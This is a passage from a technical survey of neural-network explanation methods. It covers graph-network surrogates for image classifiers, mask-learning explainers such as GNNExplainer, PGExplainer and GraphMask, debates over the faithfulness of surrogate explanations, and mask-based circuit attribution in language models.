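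## What does it show when a graph network imitates an image classifier?

Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) presented an early framework called VRX (visual reasoning explanation) in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*. They trained a graph network to give the same answers as an image classifier, then used the graph network to explain those answers. Their main targets were Xception and GoogLeNet, two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The graph network is a surrogate and raises the same doubts as other surrogates, but Ge and colleagues also checked the explanations by editing photographs and giving them back to the classifier.

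### From a photograph to a graph of concepts

VRX first collects visual concepts for each class, such as the ladder, wheels and bumper of a fire engine. It adapts ACE, which cuts images into patches, runs each patch through the classifier and groups patches with similar internal features. Each group counts as a concept and is represented by its centre (Schwalbe, *Concept Embedding Analysis*, 2022). People later look at the patches and give the concepts names like "ladder".

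With only 50 photographs of ambulances, most of the concepts ACE found were in the background. Ge and colleagues therefore used Grad-CAM, which marks the regions of an image that most affect a class score, and blanked out everything else before collecting patches. This made the concepts easier to recognise. However, if Grad-CAM misses a region that the classifier uses, VRX cannot recover it.

To explain a new photograph, VRX cuts it into patches and compares their features with those of each class's concepts. A patch counts as an instance of a concept if the distance between their features is below a threshold. Ge and colleagues write that the distance must be "larger than" the threshold. This is probably a mistake, since *The two-way knowledge interaction interface between humans and neural networks* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reuses the method and requires a smaller distance. If a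 concept doesn't appear in the photograph, VRX gives it a placeholder node whose features all equal the same small constant.

The concepts of a class form a graph in which every concept links to every other. Four concepts give 12 directed links, and each link initially holds the image coordinates of its two patches. VRX builds a separate graph for every candidate class, so one photograph produces a fire engine graph, an ambulance graph and so on. It can therefore address questions like "why not an ambulance?" as well as "why a fire engine?"

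### Training the surrogate

The graph network then runs three rounds of message passing. In the notation used earlier, the update for concept $i$ in the graph of class $c$ is

$$s_i(t+1) = W_1 s_i(t) + \sum_{j \in N_i} W_3\big[\,e^c_{ji}\, W_2 s_j(t)\ \big\|\ x_{ji}(t)\,\big].$$

All classes share the same $W$ matrices. The edge weight $e^c_{ji}$ is a single trained number that scales the message from concept $j$ to concept $i$, and $x_{ji}$ holds the link's features, which start as coordinates. After the last round, each node has 32 numbers and each link has 5, so a graph with four concepts and 12 links yields 4 × 32 + 12 × 5 = 188 numbers. A final layer combines the numbers from all the class graphs into one score per class.

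Training minimises the difference between these scores and the classifier's own:

$$L = \big\|\,\sigma(G(h)) - \sigma(F(I))\,\big\|_1.$$

Here $F(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, $G(h)$ is the graph network's output for the graphs $h$ built from that image, and $\sigma$ puts both on the same scale. If the classifier gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the graph network gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.2. The formula doesn't use the correct label, so the graph network should copy the classifier's mistakes too. In one of the paper's examples, both networks classify a fire engine as an ambulance.

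Ge and colleagues also masked one detected concept at random during training, so the surrogate had to match the classifier on incomplete images as well as ordinary ones.

### Contribution scores and edge weights

VRX calculates its explanation from the gradients of the trained graph network. Let $z_i$ be the list of 188 numbers for class graph $i$, and $y^c$ the graph network's score for class $c$. The contribution of the graph is

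$$\text{contribution}_i = \left(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top} z_i.$$

If two of the numbers are 2 and 3, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.4, they contribute 1.0 and −1.2. Each number belongs to one node or one link, so the total splits into a score for every concept and every relation between concepts. Ge and colleagues show these scores as colours, with blue for a positive contribution.

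These gradients pass through the graph network but not through Xception, so the scores directly describe only the surrogate. A node's score also reflects more than its own patch. After three rounds of messages, the state of the "wheel" node includes information from the ladder and the bumper.

The edge weights $e^c_{ji}$ resemble attention weights, but they don't depend on the input. VRX learns one number for each class and pair of concepts and uses it for every photograph, whereas a GAT computes a new weight for each input from the features of the two nodes. If a tree hides a fire engine's ladder, a GAT can change the weight on the ladder's message, while VRX multiplies the placeholder's message by the usual weight. VRX also doesn't use a softmax, so its weights need not add up to 1. Doubling all of them and halving $W_2$ would leave the output unchanged, so only their relative sizes carry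 information.

The edge weights can therefore summarise what the surrogate learned about fire engines in general, but anything specific to one photograph has to come from the node and link features.

### Editing photographs that Xception misclassified

Ge and colleagues tested the explanations on photographs that Xception had misclassified. In one, Xception labelled a fire engine as an ambulance, and VRX gave the wheel patch a negative contribution to "fire engine". They replaced that patch with a wheel patch that had a high score in another fire engine photograph, and Xception then classified the image correctly.

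After edits guided by VRX, only 5 of 119 misclassified images were still wrong. Pasting in random patches instead left 117 wrong. Leaving the bad concepts alone and replacing good concepts with equally good ones from other images of the same class left 115 wrong.

The random patches rule out the possibility that almost any disturbance would correct Xception's answer. The swaps between good concepts show that pasting in a patch from the right class is not enough to correct it. Together, the controls make it likely that VRX found places where the evidence for the correct class was weak, and that this weakness affected Xception's answer.

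But the guided edits also added more evidence than either control. They replaced a poor example of a concept with a good one, while the second control replaced one good example with another and so added little evidence. A fairer control would replace an equally poor patch chosen without the graph network, such as the patch whose features are furthest from the centre of its concept. Finding that patch requires only the first stage of VRX. If replacing it corrected nearly as many images, the graph and its training would have added little to the diagnosis.

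The test also provides little evidence about the links. VRX attributed 5 of the errors to concepts alone, 6 to structure alone and 108 to both, but the edits the paper describes for this test replace or delete patches. In separate examples, Ge and colleagues moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, and VRX's scores for the links to the wheels fell. This shows that the surrogate is sensitive to position. To show that Xception is similarly sensitive, they would have to compare how far each network's output moves over many such edits.

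### Poses in the iLab-20M test

In a second experiment, Ge and colleagues tested whether VRX could diagnose a fault in a network's training. They trained ResNet-18, a small classifier, on 1,000 images each of buses, military vehicles and tanks from iLab-20M, a collection of photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. They deliberately showed each class in only one pose. The test set contained every class in all three poses, and the classifier's average accuracy was 50%.

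When the classifier mistook a military vehicle for a tank, VRX usually showed the visual concepts supporting the correct class and the relations between them mostly counting against it. This suggested that the parts looked right but their arrangement was unfamiliar. Adding 450 training images of military vehicles, 150 in each of the three poses, raised accuracy to 60%. Adding 450 images in the original pose left it at 50%.

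That control rules out the number of extra images as the cause of the improvement, so the variety of poses mattered. But VRX may not have been needed to find this out, because the researchers had built the bias into the data and anyone who looked through the training set could have suggested the same remedy. The improvement also doesn't confirm that ResNet-18 represents relations between parts, since new poses would help even a classifier that had memorised outlines. A stronger test would use several networks with different hidden faults and show only the explanations to the people choosing the remedies.

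He, Shen and colleagues extended the idea by letting people edit the concept graphs. They trained VGG-16, an older image classifier, on 30 classes of military and other vehicles. It often confused three types of aircraft carrier. People changed some of the carriers' concepts, for instance replacing a patch of background with the ship's island, and added or removed links. The researchers trained a new graph network on the edited graphs, then trained VGG-16 to match its outputs on those classes.

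Accuracy rose from 69% to 74%, from 71% to 76% and from 59% to 66% on the three carriers. The same procedure with unedited graphs gave 69%, 70% and 58%, so the human edits probably caused the gains. With 70 test images per class, each gain is only about three to five images. The new graph network also learned from the correct labels instead of VGG-16's answers. The experiment therefore supports using concept graphs to give a classifier new information, but is much weaker evidence that the original graphs described how VGG-16 worked.

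### Why agreement is not enough

VRX trains the surrogate to agree with the target network. Unlike the two pocket calculators described earlier, which agree on every product, two networks that use different features may disagree on an unusual input. Suppose every image in a collection shows either a red fire engine with a ladder or an ambulance that is not red and has no ladder. If the target network uses only colour and the surrogate uses only ladders, they agree on every image, including new ones from the same source.

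The target classifies a white fire engine with a ladder as an ambulance, while the surrogate classifies it as a fire engine. For a red ambulance without a ladder, the target's answer is fire engine and the surrogate's is ambulance. Agreement is 0% on images like these, where colour and the presence of a ladder indicate different classes. If such images make up a share $q$ of a test set, overall agreement is $1 - q$, which is 99.5% when they are one in every 200 images.

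VRX has some protection against this problem. Its node features come from the classifier, so the surrogate can't use visual information that the classifier discarded at that stage, though it may use information that the classifier's later layers ignore. Masking a concept during training also separates it from the others. But masking a ladder removes both its colour and shape, so masking can't show which one Xception relied on.

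Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found such gaps in real networks. They trained small transformers on strings of 20 types of brackets, where each bracket must be closed by one of the same type. They simplified the vectors that determine the second layer's attention, keeping as few as four dimensions. On familiar bracket structures, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On new structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

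A different simplification, which put all the attention on one position, matched the original model on new structures but did slightly better when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original. These simplified models were edited copies that kept the rest of the original's weights. There is even less reason to expect a surrogate trained from scratch to use the original's method.

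Simplification can also remove a feature entirely without causing errors on easy cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example in which a network's two main directions of variation were enough to identify an easy feature perfectly. A harder feature, which the network had also learned, could not be identified better than chance until the simplified version kept at least four directions.

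### Rudin's objection and the reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects this use of surrogates for decisions that seriously affect people's lives. She argues that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the black box and could replace it. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell which explanations to distrust. They also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

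Rudin also argues that a surrogate can mislead even when it agrees almost perfectly with the original model. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could predict the tool's scores fairly well from race even if the tool used only age and criminal history. She thinks the news organisation ProPublica was misled in this way when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She recommends calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" and, where the stakes are high, using a model that people can understand in the first place.

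*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations are legitimate when people state their limits and test them, because science often learns from simplified models. Its main example is a study of pancreatic tissue in which explanations of a classifier led researchers to measure the distance between fat cells and clusters of hormone-producing cells. The researchers found that this distance was shorter in people with type 2 diabetes.

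That finding stands whether or not the explanation was faithful to the classifier, because the researchers checked it in the tissue. Oh's argument is therefore a better defence of surrogates as a source of hypotheses than as accounts of a network. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes how well a model predicts a phenomenon from what the model relies on to predict it.

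The better reply to Rudin on faithfulness is to test the surrogate with interventions. Her first argument applies to an explanation that must reproduce every output. A narrower claim, such as "Xception would change its answer if this wheel were clearer", can be true even if the surrogate is wrong about other images, and researchers can check it. Someone with access to COMPAS could likewise change a person's age and criminal history in the input while keeping race the same. A surrogate based only on race would predict no change in the score.

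*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) generalises this by treating an explanation as a surrogate for answering a chosen set of causal questions about the target. Two incompatible explanations will score equally well if those questions can't distinguish them. In the earlier example, unedited photographs can't show whether the classifier relies on colour or ladders, but repainting one fire engine can. The result still covers only the kinds of change that somebody has tried.

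Researchers can also build interventions into the training goal. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) fits a surrogate that uses a language model's attention weights as features to predict how the model's output probabilities change when parts of its input are removed. Such a surrogate has to match the target's reactions to changes, not just its outputs on intact inputs. VRX's random masking also builds interventions into training, but to a lesser extent.

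### Distill n' Explain and very simple surrogates

A surrogate also has to be easier to understand than its target. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) recommends making the surrogate as simple as possible, since a complex one would itself need interpreting. VRX has this weakness because people need a separate gradient-based method to interpret its three-layer graph network.

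Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023), in *Distill n' Explain*, avoid that step by using a linear surrogate. Their target is itself a GNN that classifies the nodes of a graph, and their method, DnX, needs only its outputs. The surrogate computes

$$\hat{Y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\tilde{A}^L X \Theta\big),$$

where $X$ holds the node features, $\Theta$ the learned parameters, and $\tilde{A}$ the links, scaled by how many each node has. Raising $\tilde{A}$ to the power $L$ spreads information over $L$ links. Before the softmax, the scores for a node are just a sum with one term for each nearby node, plus a constant. A fast version of the method, FastDnX, ranks the nodes by how much each term contributes to that total. The split is exact for the surrogate, so the main uncertainty is whether the surrogate resembles the target.

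Pereira and colleagues prove a bound on that uncertainty. Let $\Phi$ be the target, $\Psi$ the surrogate, $g$ the original graph and $g_E$ the same graph after weighting its nodes by the explanation. Then

$$\|\Phi(g) - \Phi(g_E)\| \le \|\Phi(g) - \Psi(g)\| + \|\Psi(g) - \Psi(g_E)\| + \|\Psi(g_E) - \Phi(g_E)\|.$$

If the surrogate's output is always within $\alpha$ of the target's, the first and last terms add at most $2\alpha$, so an explanation that preserves the surrogate's prediction must nearly preserve the target's as well. But $\alpha$ must also cover the weighted graph $g_E$, and the surrogate trains only on the original graph. In the fire engine example, $\alpha$ would be zero on the ordinary photographs and very large on the altered ones.

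Across eight datasets, the surrogate agreed with a GCN target on 86.6% to 99.9% of nodes. Agreement was lowest on BA-Community, an artificial graph in which small patterns, or motifs, are attached to a random network. The benchmark counts the nodes of the motif as the correct explanation. DnX still found 94.6% of them and FastDnX 95.4%, compared with 92.2% for the best earlier method. The low agreement did little harm to these scores because the benchmark only required telling motif nodes from the rest. The surrogate could do this, although it often confused one motif node's class with another's.

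Pereira and colleagues then tried a baseline that ranks nodes using only $\tilde{A}^3$, without using the target network. It scored 98.1% on BA-Community and between 90.4% and 99.9% on the other five artificial datasets, and would have come first on all six. High scores on these datasets therefore can't show that an explainer has learned anything about its target. They also don't expect their method to work well unchanged on predictions about whole graphs, where linear surrogates are less accurate.

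*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) measures both the agreement between the predictions of the original GNN and the surrogate, and the overlap between the links an explainer ranks as most important in each. A large overlap is better evidence than matching predictions, but it could also occur because the explainer ranks the same links highly for any network, as the baseline based on $\tilde{A}^3$ would.

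### Surrogates with GAT layers

*Beyond Heatmaps* (Hossain, Amirli and colleagues, 2026) puts a GAT layer on top of an image classifier's concepts, though for a slightly different purpose. Its method, G-CBM, passes patches of an image through a frozen network such as ResNet-50 and finds recurring visual concepts in the features. Each concept becomes a node that combines the patches in which it appears. The GAT layer connects all the nodes and predicts the class, so its attention weights change with every image, unlike VRX's edge weights.

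The GAT trains on the correct labels rather than ResNet-50's answers, so G-CBM is a new classifier built from ResNet-50's features, not a surrogate for the ResNet-50 classifier. On HAM10000, a collection of skin images, it reached an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.891 for an ordinary ResNet-50. This improvement also illustrates that shared features don't guarantee a shared method, since classifiers can use features from the same type of network and still give different answers.

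Hossain and colleagues also replaced the GAT with two simpler classifiers. On HAM10000, AUROC fell to 0.856 with a small MLP and 0.850 with a linear classifier, and the GAT also scored higher on the other three datasets. But the GAT processes the concept nodes separately before combining them, while the simpler classifiers appear to receive features that have already been pooled, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of learned attention. Testing that would require a graph network that gives every neighbour the same weight, as in the original GAT experiment on proteins.

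The concept ranking for G-CBM uses gradients instead of attention weights. Removing the top-ranked concepts lowered the predicted class's probability faster than removing random ones, which supports the claim that the ranking identifies the concepts G-CBM relies on. This doesn't test whether the original ResNet-50 classifier relies on them too, because the removals take place inside G-CBM.

Recent surrogates for language models have taken other forms. *Learning to Explain* (2025), for example, trains a model to match a language model's classifications by comparing sentences with typical examples it has learned. The training also uses scores for how much each token influenced the language model, so that the surrogate focuses on the same words. A GAT could serve as a surrogate for either kind of target if researchers trained it on the target's outputs, including outputs for edited inputs. They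 could then make new edits in which colour and shape, or race and age, no longer go together, and compare the change the GAT predicts with the change in the target's output.

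## How does a trained explainer choose the parts that matter?

A surrogate can match a target network's outputs while computing them differently. In mask learning, the main alternative to imitation, the explainer chooses which parts to keep and the target itself runs on those parts. Training adjusts the choice until the target gives nearly the same answer from as few parts as possible. Researchers developed many of these methods to explain GNNs, where the parts are usually links in the input graph.

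### GNNExplainer and the mask-learning objective

Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, explain one prediction at a time. If a GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic (able to cause genetic mutations), the explanation is a small part of the molecule, $G_S$, that still leads the GNN to this answer. They define the best part as the one that has the highest mutual information with the answer $Y$:

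$$\max_{G_S}\ \mathrm{MI}(Y, G_S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G = G_S).$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how uncertain the target is. $H(Y)$ does not depend on $G_S$, so the formula favours the part that leaves the target least uncertain.

Choosing the part with the lowest entropy can favour the wrong part. Suppose the target gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.7 on the whole molecule, so the entropy is 0.61. A part that lowers the probability to 0.01 has an entropy of 0.06, so it would count as a better explanation even though it reverses the prediction. The version that Ying and colleagues optimise avoids this by scoring each part on the probability of $\hat y$, the class the target originally predicted.

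A molecule with 30 links has over a billion possible subgraphs, which is too many to try. GNNExplainer instead gives each link a number $M_{ij}$, and a sigmoid function turns this into a weight $m_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The target runs with its links scaled by these weights, and gradient descent adjusts them. With the two penalties written out, it minimises

$$-\log P(\hat y \mid A \odot m) \;+\; \lambda_s \sum_{ij} m_{ij} \;+\; \lambda_e \sum_{ij} H(m_{ij}),$$

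where $A$ holds the graph's links. The size penalty, with strength $\lambda_s$, makes every kept link cost something. The entropy penalty, with strength $\lambda_e$, is zero for weights of 0 and 1 and highest at 0.5, so it pushes the mask towards clear decisions. Without it, the mask could contain many half-strength links, which the target never encountered in training. At the end, GNNExplainer drops the links with low weights.

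GNNExplainer can also learn a mask over node features. Setting a feature to zero doesn't always remove its information, because zero may be an important value. It therefore replaces masked features with values drawn from the data.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs such as BA-Shapes, which attaches 80 five-node "houses" to a random network and labels each node by its position in a house. The links of the house count as the correct explanation. GNNExplainer outperformed the alternatives by 17.1% on average. One alternative averaged a GAT's attention weights over its layers, but the GAT was a separate network trained on the same data, so the two methods explained different networks. Pereira and colleagues later showed that a baseline can do well on these datasets without using the network being explained.

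### PGExplainer

In *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020) replaced GNNExplainer's separate masks with one small network that can score any link. *Parametric Generative Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2024) uses this difference to classify explainers as "non-parameterized" or "parameterized".

PGExplainer takes the final state $z_i$ of each node, called its embedding, from the target. To explain the classification of a whole graph, it scores the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ with a small MLP:

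$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}_\Psi\big([z_i \,\|\, z_j]\big).$$

To explain the classification of a single node, it adds that node's embedding to the input, since a link can matter for one node and not for another. A high score means a high probability of keeping the link. A yes/no draw would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so PGExplainer draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 for each link and computes a weight from it:

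$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right).$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1, but very low values can hinder training, so Luo and colleagues lowered it only from 5 to 2.

The target then runs on the weighted graph. Training minimises

$$-\sum_{i}\sum_{k}\sum_{c} P\big(c \mid G^{(i)}\big)\,\log P\big(c \mid \hat G^{(i,k)}\big)$$

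over many graphs $i$, random samples $k$ and classes $c$, along with size and entropy penalties like those in GNNExplainer. Only the scorer's parameters $\Psi$ change.

As an example, take a molecule with three links and a toy target that gives "mutagenic" the probability $\sigma(4w_1 + w_2 - 2)$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights of the first two links. The third link has no effect. On the whole molecule, every weight is 1 and the probability is 0.95. One training step goes as follows:

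1. The scorer gives the links scores of 2, 0 and −1, which correspond to probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.27 of being kept.
2. With random draws of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5 and a temperature of 2, the weights are 0.64, 0.55 and 0.38.
3. On the weighted molecule, the target's probability for "mutagenic" is $\sigma(4 \times 0.64 + 0.55 - 2)$, or 0.75.
4. The loss is 0.34, compared with 0.19 if the target had given its original answer. Its gradients with respect to the three scores are −0.092, −0.025 and 0.

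The step therefore pushes the first score up almost four times as strongly as the second. Changing the third score wouldn't improve the prediction, so the size penalty can reduce that link's weight. Because the gradients change the shared scorer, links with similar embeddings in other molecules will tend to get higher scores too.

Luo and colleagues report that PGExplainer improved AUROC over earlier methods by up to 13.0% for node classification and 24.7% for graph classification, in relative terms. They also report that it was up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer, not counting PGExplainer's training time but counting the optimisation GNNExplainer must run for each case.

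### GraphMask and hindsight bias

Fitting each mask separately can also produce wrong explanations. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov, 2020) showed this on a task where it was known which links mattered. Each graph was a star with 6 to 12 coloured links, and the target model had to predict whether there were more links of one colour than of another. It classified every example correctly, which required counting all the links of both colours.

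Suppose a star graph has four black links, two blue ones and three red ones, and the question is whether the black links outnumber the blue ones. A search that is given the answer, yes, can keep one black link and discard the other eight links, since one is still more than zero. For a star where the answer is no, the search can discard every link. Both masks preserve the answer, but neither reflects how the target model counted. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this hindsight bias.

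Their method, GraphMask, uses a small shared network to decide whether each message in each layer of the target is needed. For the message $m$ from node $u$ to node $v$ in layer $k$, it computes a gate $z$, which is 0 or 1, and replaces the message with

$$\tilde m = z\,m + (1 - z)\,b^{(k)}.$$

The baseline $b^{(k)}$ is a learned list of numbers that is the same for every dropped message in the layer. The researchers replace messages with it rather than delete them, because deletion can disturb a GNN that relies on nodes having a certain number of neighbours. If replacing a message with the baseline doesn't change the answer, the message's specific content was not needed.

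The gate network receives only the two node states and the message at that point in the computation, so it can't look ahead to the answer. Training uses the objective

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \min_{\pi,\,b}\ \sum_{G}\Big[\,\text{messages kept} + \lambda\big(D[f(G)\,\|\,f(G_S)] - \beta\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ measures how far the masked output $f(G_S)$ moves from the original $f(G)$, $\beta$ is the largest change allowed, and $\pi$ holds the gate network's parameters. When the output changes by more than $\beta$, $\lambda$ rises and preserving the output becomes more important than dropping messages.

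On the star graphs, GNNExplainer kept only relevant links but found 16.8% of them, for an F1 score of 28.7%. GraphMask's F1 score was 99.4%, but it fell to 41.2% when the gates were fitted separately to each test case, which is strong evidence that the separate fitting causes the problem. The comparison doesn't include PGExplainer, which also has a shared scorer but uses the target's final embeddings, so it has more access to the answer than GraphMask's gates do.

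Schlichtkrull and colleagues also applied GraphMask to a question-answering model with a three-layer GNN. The shared version of GraphMask kept 27% of the links and changed accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points. About half of the links it kept were in the bottom layer, whereas 91.0% of those kept by the version fitted case by case were in the top layer. Removing the bottom layer's links lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, so the shared version fits the model's behaviour much better.

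Earlier tests had suggested that links between words referring to the same thing, such as a name and a pronoun, added little to this model. GraphMask kept some of these links, and only 2.3% of the ones it kept joined mentions that also matched as text, compared with 32.4% of all such links. Schlichtkrull and colleagues conclude that the model relies on these links in harder cases, where matching the text doesn't work.

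### Gem and precomputed effects

Lin, Lan and Li (2021), in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, separate measuring the target from training the explainer. Their method, Gem, first deletes each link $e_j$ from each training graph in turn and records how much the target's error increases:

$$\Delta_j = L\big(y, f(G \setminus e_j)\big) - L\big(y, f(G)\big).$$

Gem keeps the links with the largest effects, subject to rules such as requiring a molecule's explanation to be connected. A graph network then learns to reproduce these masks. This network uses three GCN layers to compute a state for each node, then scores each link by applying a sigmoid to the dot product of its two nodes' states. Gem uses only the target model's outputs, so it can explain a model whose internals are hidden.

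The training masks have two weaknesses. Deleting links one at a time makes redundant links look useless. The error is also measured against the correct label $y$ rather than the target's prediction. If the target misclassifies a molecule, a link that caused the mistake has a negative effect, because deleting it reduces the error. Gem would therefore favour evidence for the correct label over evidence that led to the wrong prediction.

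Once trained, Gem explains a new graph without running the target. If the target's weights changed, Gem would keep giving the same explanations until it was retrained. PGExplainer's explanations could change immediately, because the embeddings it takes as input would change.

### What the attention weights in MotifExplainer mean

Yu and Gao (2022), in *MotifExplainer*, use an attention layer to explain another network. Their method first divides a graph into motifs, which by default are its cycles and any links outside them. It runs each motif alone through the target's feature extractor, the part before the final classifier, to get an embedding $m_j$. It also runs the whole graph to get an embedding $h$. The attention layer has one trained matrix, $W$, and computes

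$$\alpha_j = \frac{\exp(m_j^\top W h)}{\sum_k \exp(m_k^\top W h)}, \qquad h' = \sum_j \alpha_j m_j.$$

The target's own classifier then turns $h'$ into a prediction, and training adjusts $W$ to bring this close to the target's original prediction. (The paper's algorithm lists the dataset's labels as input instead, which would make a difference whenever the target is wrong.)

The weight $\alpha_j$ is therefore motif $j$'s share of a substitute embedding that should lead the target's classifier to the same answer. The target never computes this substitute when it classifies the graph. The weight doesn't measure how much of the prediction the motif caused, because a motif's effect depends on both its weight and its embedding.

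Different weights can give the same prediction. Suppose the classifier is linear and three motifs score 3, 1 and −1 for "mutagenic", while the whole molecule scores 2. Weights of 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20 give a combined score of 2, and so do weights of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05. By default, MotifExplainer selects every motif with more than the average weight, here one third. It would select only the first motif with the first set of weights, but the first two motifs with the second set. Using one $W$ for all the training graphs limits which weights are possible, but we can't tell from the prediction on this molecule which explanation is right.

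The calculation resembles one step of a GAT in which a node for the whole graph attends to a node for each motif, but it uses a different scoring formula and the motifs don't exchange messages. Because the target processes each motif separately, the method can miss effects that depend on two motifs occurring together.

Yu and Gao describe attention as just a tool for selecting motifs and evaluate the selections separately. Their fidelity score is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the target receives only the explanation, so lower is better. On MUTAG, a collection of 4,337 molecules, with about 70% of the links removed, the drop was 0.260 for GNNExplainer, 0.241 for PGExplainer and 0.031 for MotifExplainer. A version that used attention over single links instead of motifs scored 0.166, so most of the improvement over PGExplainer came from using motifs.

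### Cost and later comparisons

The methods differ in what they learn from and in how much of the target they use.

| Method | What it is fitted to | What it reads from the target for a new case | Work for a new case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | The target's prediction on that case | Outputs and gradients | A new optimisation |
| PGExplainer | The target's predictions on sampled subgraphs | Final node embeddings | One pass of the scorer over the links |
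| GraphMask | The target's outputs and the number of messages kept | Node states and messages in every layer | One pass of the gates through the layers |
| Gem | The measured effects of deleting single links | Nothing | One run of a small graph network |
| MotifExplainer | The target's prediction from a mix of motifs | Embeddings of the graph and of each motif | Motif extraction and one attention step |

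Yu and Gao timed three of these on MUTAG. GNNExplainer took 24.3 seconds per molecule. PGExplainer took 0.03 seconds after 740 seconds of training, and MotifExplainer took 0.02 after 363. Including training, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer after about 31 molecules, and MotifExplainer does after about 15. MotifExplainer's times exclude finding the motifs, which took 103 seconds for the whole collection, or roughly another 0.02 seconds per molecule. Lin and colleagues measured 265 milliseconds per case for GNNExplainer on BA-Shapes, 6.7 for PGExplainer and 0.5 for Gem, so the absolute times depend heavily on the data and settings.

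Lin and colleagues also compared accuracy by giving each explanation back to the target and checking the target's prediction. On BA-Shapes, with explanations of up to five links, Gem scored 93.4%, GNNExplainer 82.4% and PGExplainer 71.9%. The 30% improvement they report is over PGExplainer, not GNNExplainer as they write. On Tree-Cycles, which attaches six-node rings to a tree, the best method depended on the size of the explanation. PGExplainer led at six links with 94.4%, while GNNExplainer scored 14.3%. At ten links, GNNExplainer led with 96.1% and PGExplainer was last with 89.4%.

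The choice of test can also reverse a result. Luo and colleagues count two chemical groups, NO₂ and NH₂, as the correct explanation for mutagenic molecules. Lin and colleagues show examples in which PGExplainer passes this test by finding the NO₂ group but fails another, because the target assigns a low probability to "mutagenic" when given only PGExplainer's explanation. This failure may be partly due to giving the target an unnatural fragment of a molecule.

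Several comparisons of explainers have used only one GNN architecture as the target, so it is hard to know whether their rankings hold for others. To address this, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) tested twelve explainers on six datasets and eight architectures, including GAT, in *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*.

### Matryoshka attribution for language models

Mask learning also works on the internal parts of language models, but choosing the penalty on mask size is difficult. A stronger penalty gives a smaller mask, so comparing circuits of different sizes means training many masks. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a learned ranking of the parts.

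Their method, MAttr, gives each component, such as an attention head, one score $S_j$. At every training step it draws a random budget $k$, which can be anywhere from 1 to one less than the number of components, and computes the mask

$$\alpha_j = \sigma(S_j + c_k), \qquad \text{with } c_k \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j \alpha_j = k.$$

For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −1, a budget of 1 gives mask values of 0.68, 0.22 and 0.10, and a budget of 2 gives 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41. Every value rises with the budget and the order stays the same, so smaller circuits always fit inside larger ones, like the Russian dolls the method is named after.

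The language model then runs on a pair of prompts like those used in activation patching. Each component's output is $\alpha_j$ times its output in the current run plus $1 - \alpha_j$ times its output in the run on the other prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to preserve the model's behaviour on the original prompt. Since the budget keeps changing, the most useful components have to come first in the ranking. The same approach can score the weight changes between two versions of a model.

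Arora and colleagues report that MAttr ranked first on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. Two older mask-learning methods did worse even when the researchers trained them separately at many mask sizes, which took about 50 times as much compute as MAttr.

The average score of 5.6 is less informative about faithfulness than it looks. The benchmark measures how strongly a circuit prefers the correct next token to an alternative, on a scale where 0 is the fully patched model and 1 is the intact model, then averages over circuit sizes. A score of 5.6 means the circuits often preferred the correct token much more strongly than the whole model did. They could do this by leaving out components that favour the alternative, but a circuit that exaggerates the model's preference doesn't reproduce the model's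 behaviour exactly.

Arora and colleagues recognise that the scale has no upper limit and that the score gives most weight to large circuits. They add a measure called compactness, which counts how often a circuit still favours the correct token and gives small circuits more weight. On this measure, MAttr loses its lead in some settings and scores slightly below integrated gradients.

MAttr learns one set of scores for a whole dataset, so it can't show that a component matters for one prompt but not for another. Arora and colleagues suggest training a network to compute the scores from the model's internal representations or from features of the prompt. That would be much like the step from GNNExplainer to PGExplainer. MAttr uses no graph network, but the network that computes the scores could be one.

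## Can a graph network find the circuit behind a transformer's behaviour?

MAttr must learn new scores for every model and dataset. Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), Tan and colleagues' method, trains one graph network on many small transformers with known circuits, then uses it to score the links in other transformers. In their tests, GCL ranked links nearly as well as the best methods that analyse each transformer separately, but it was worse at picking out the exact circuit.

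### The component graph

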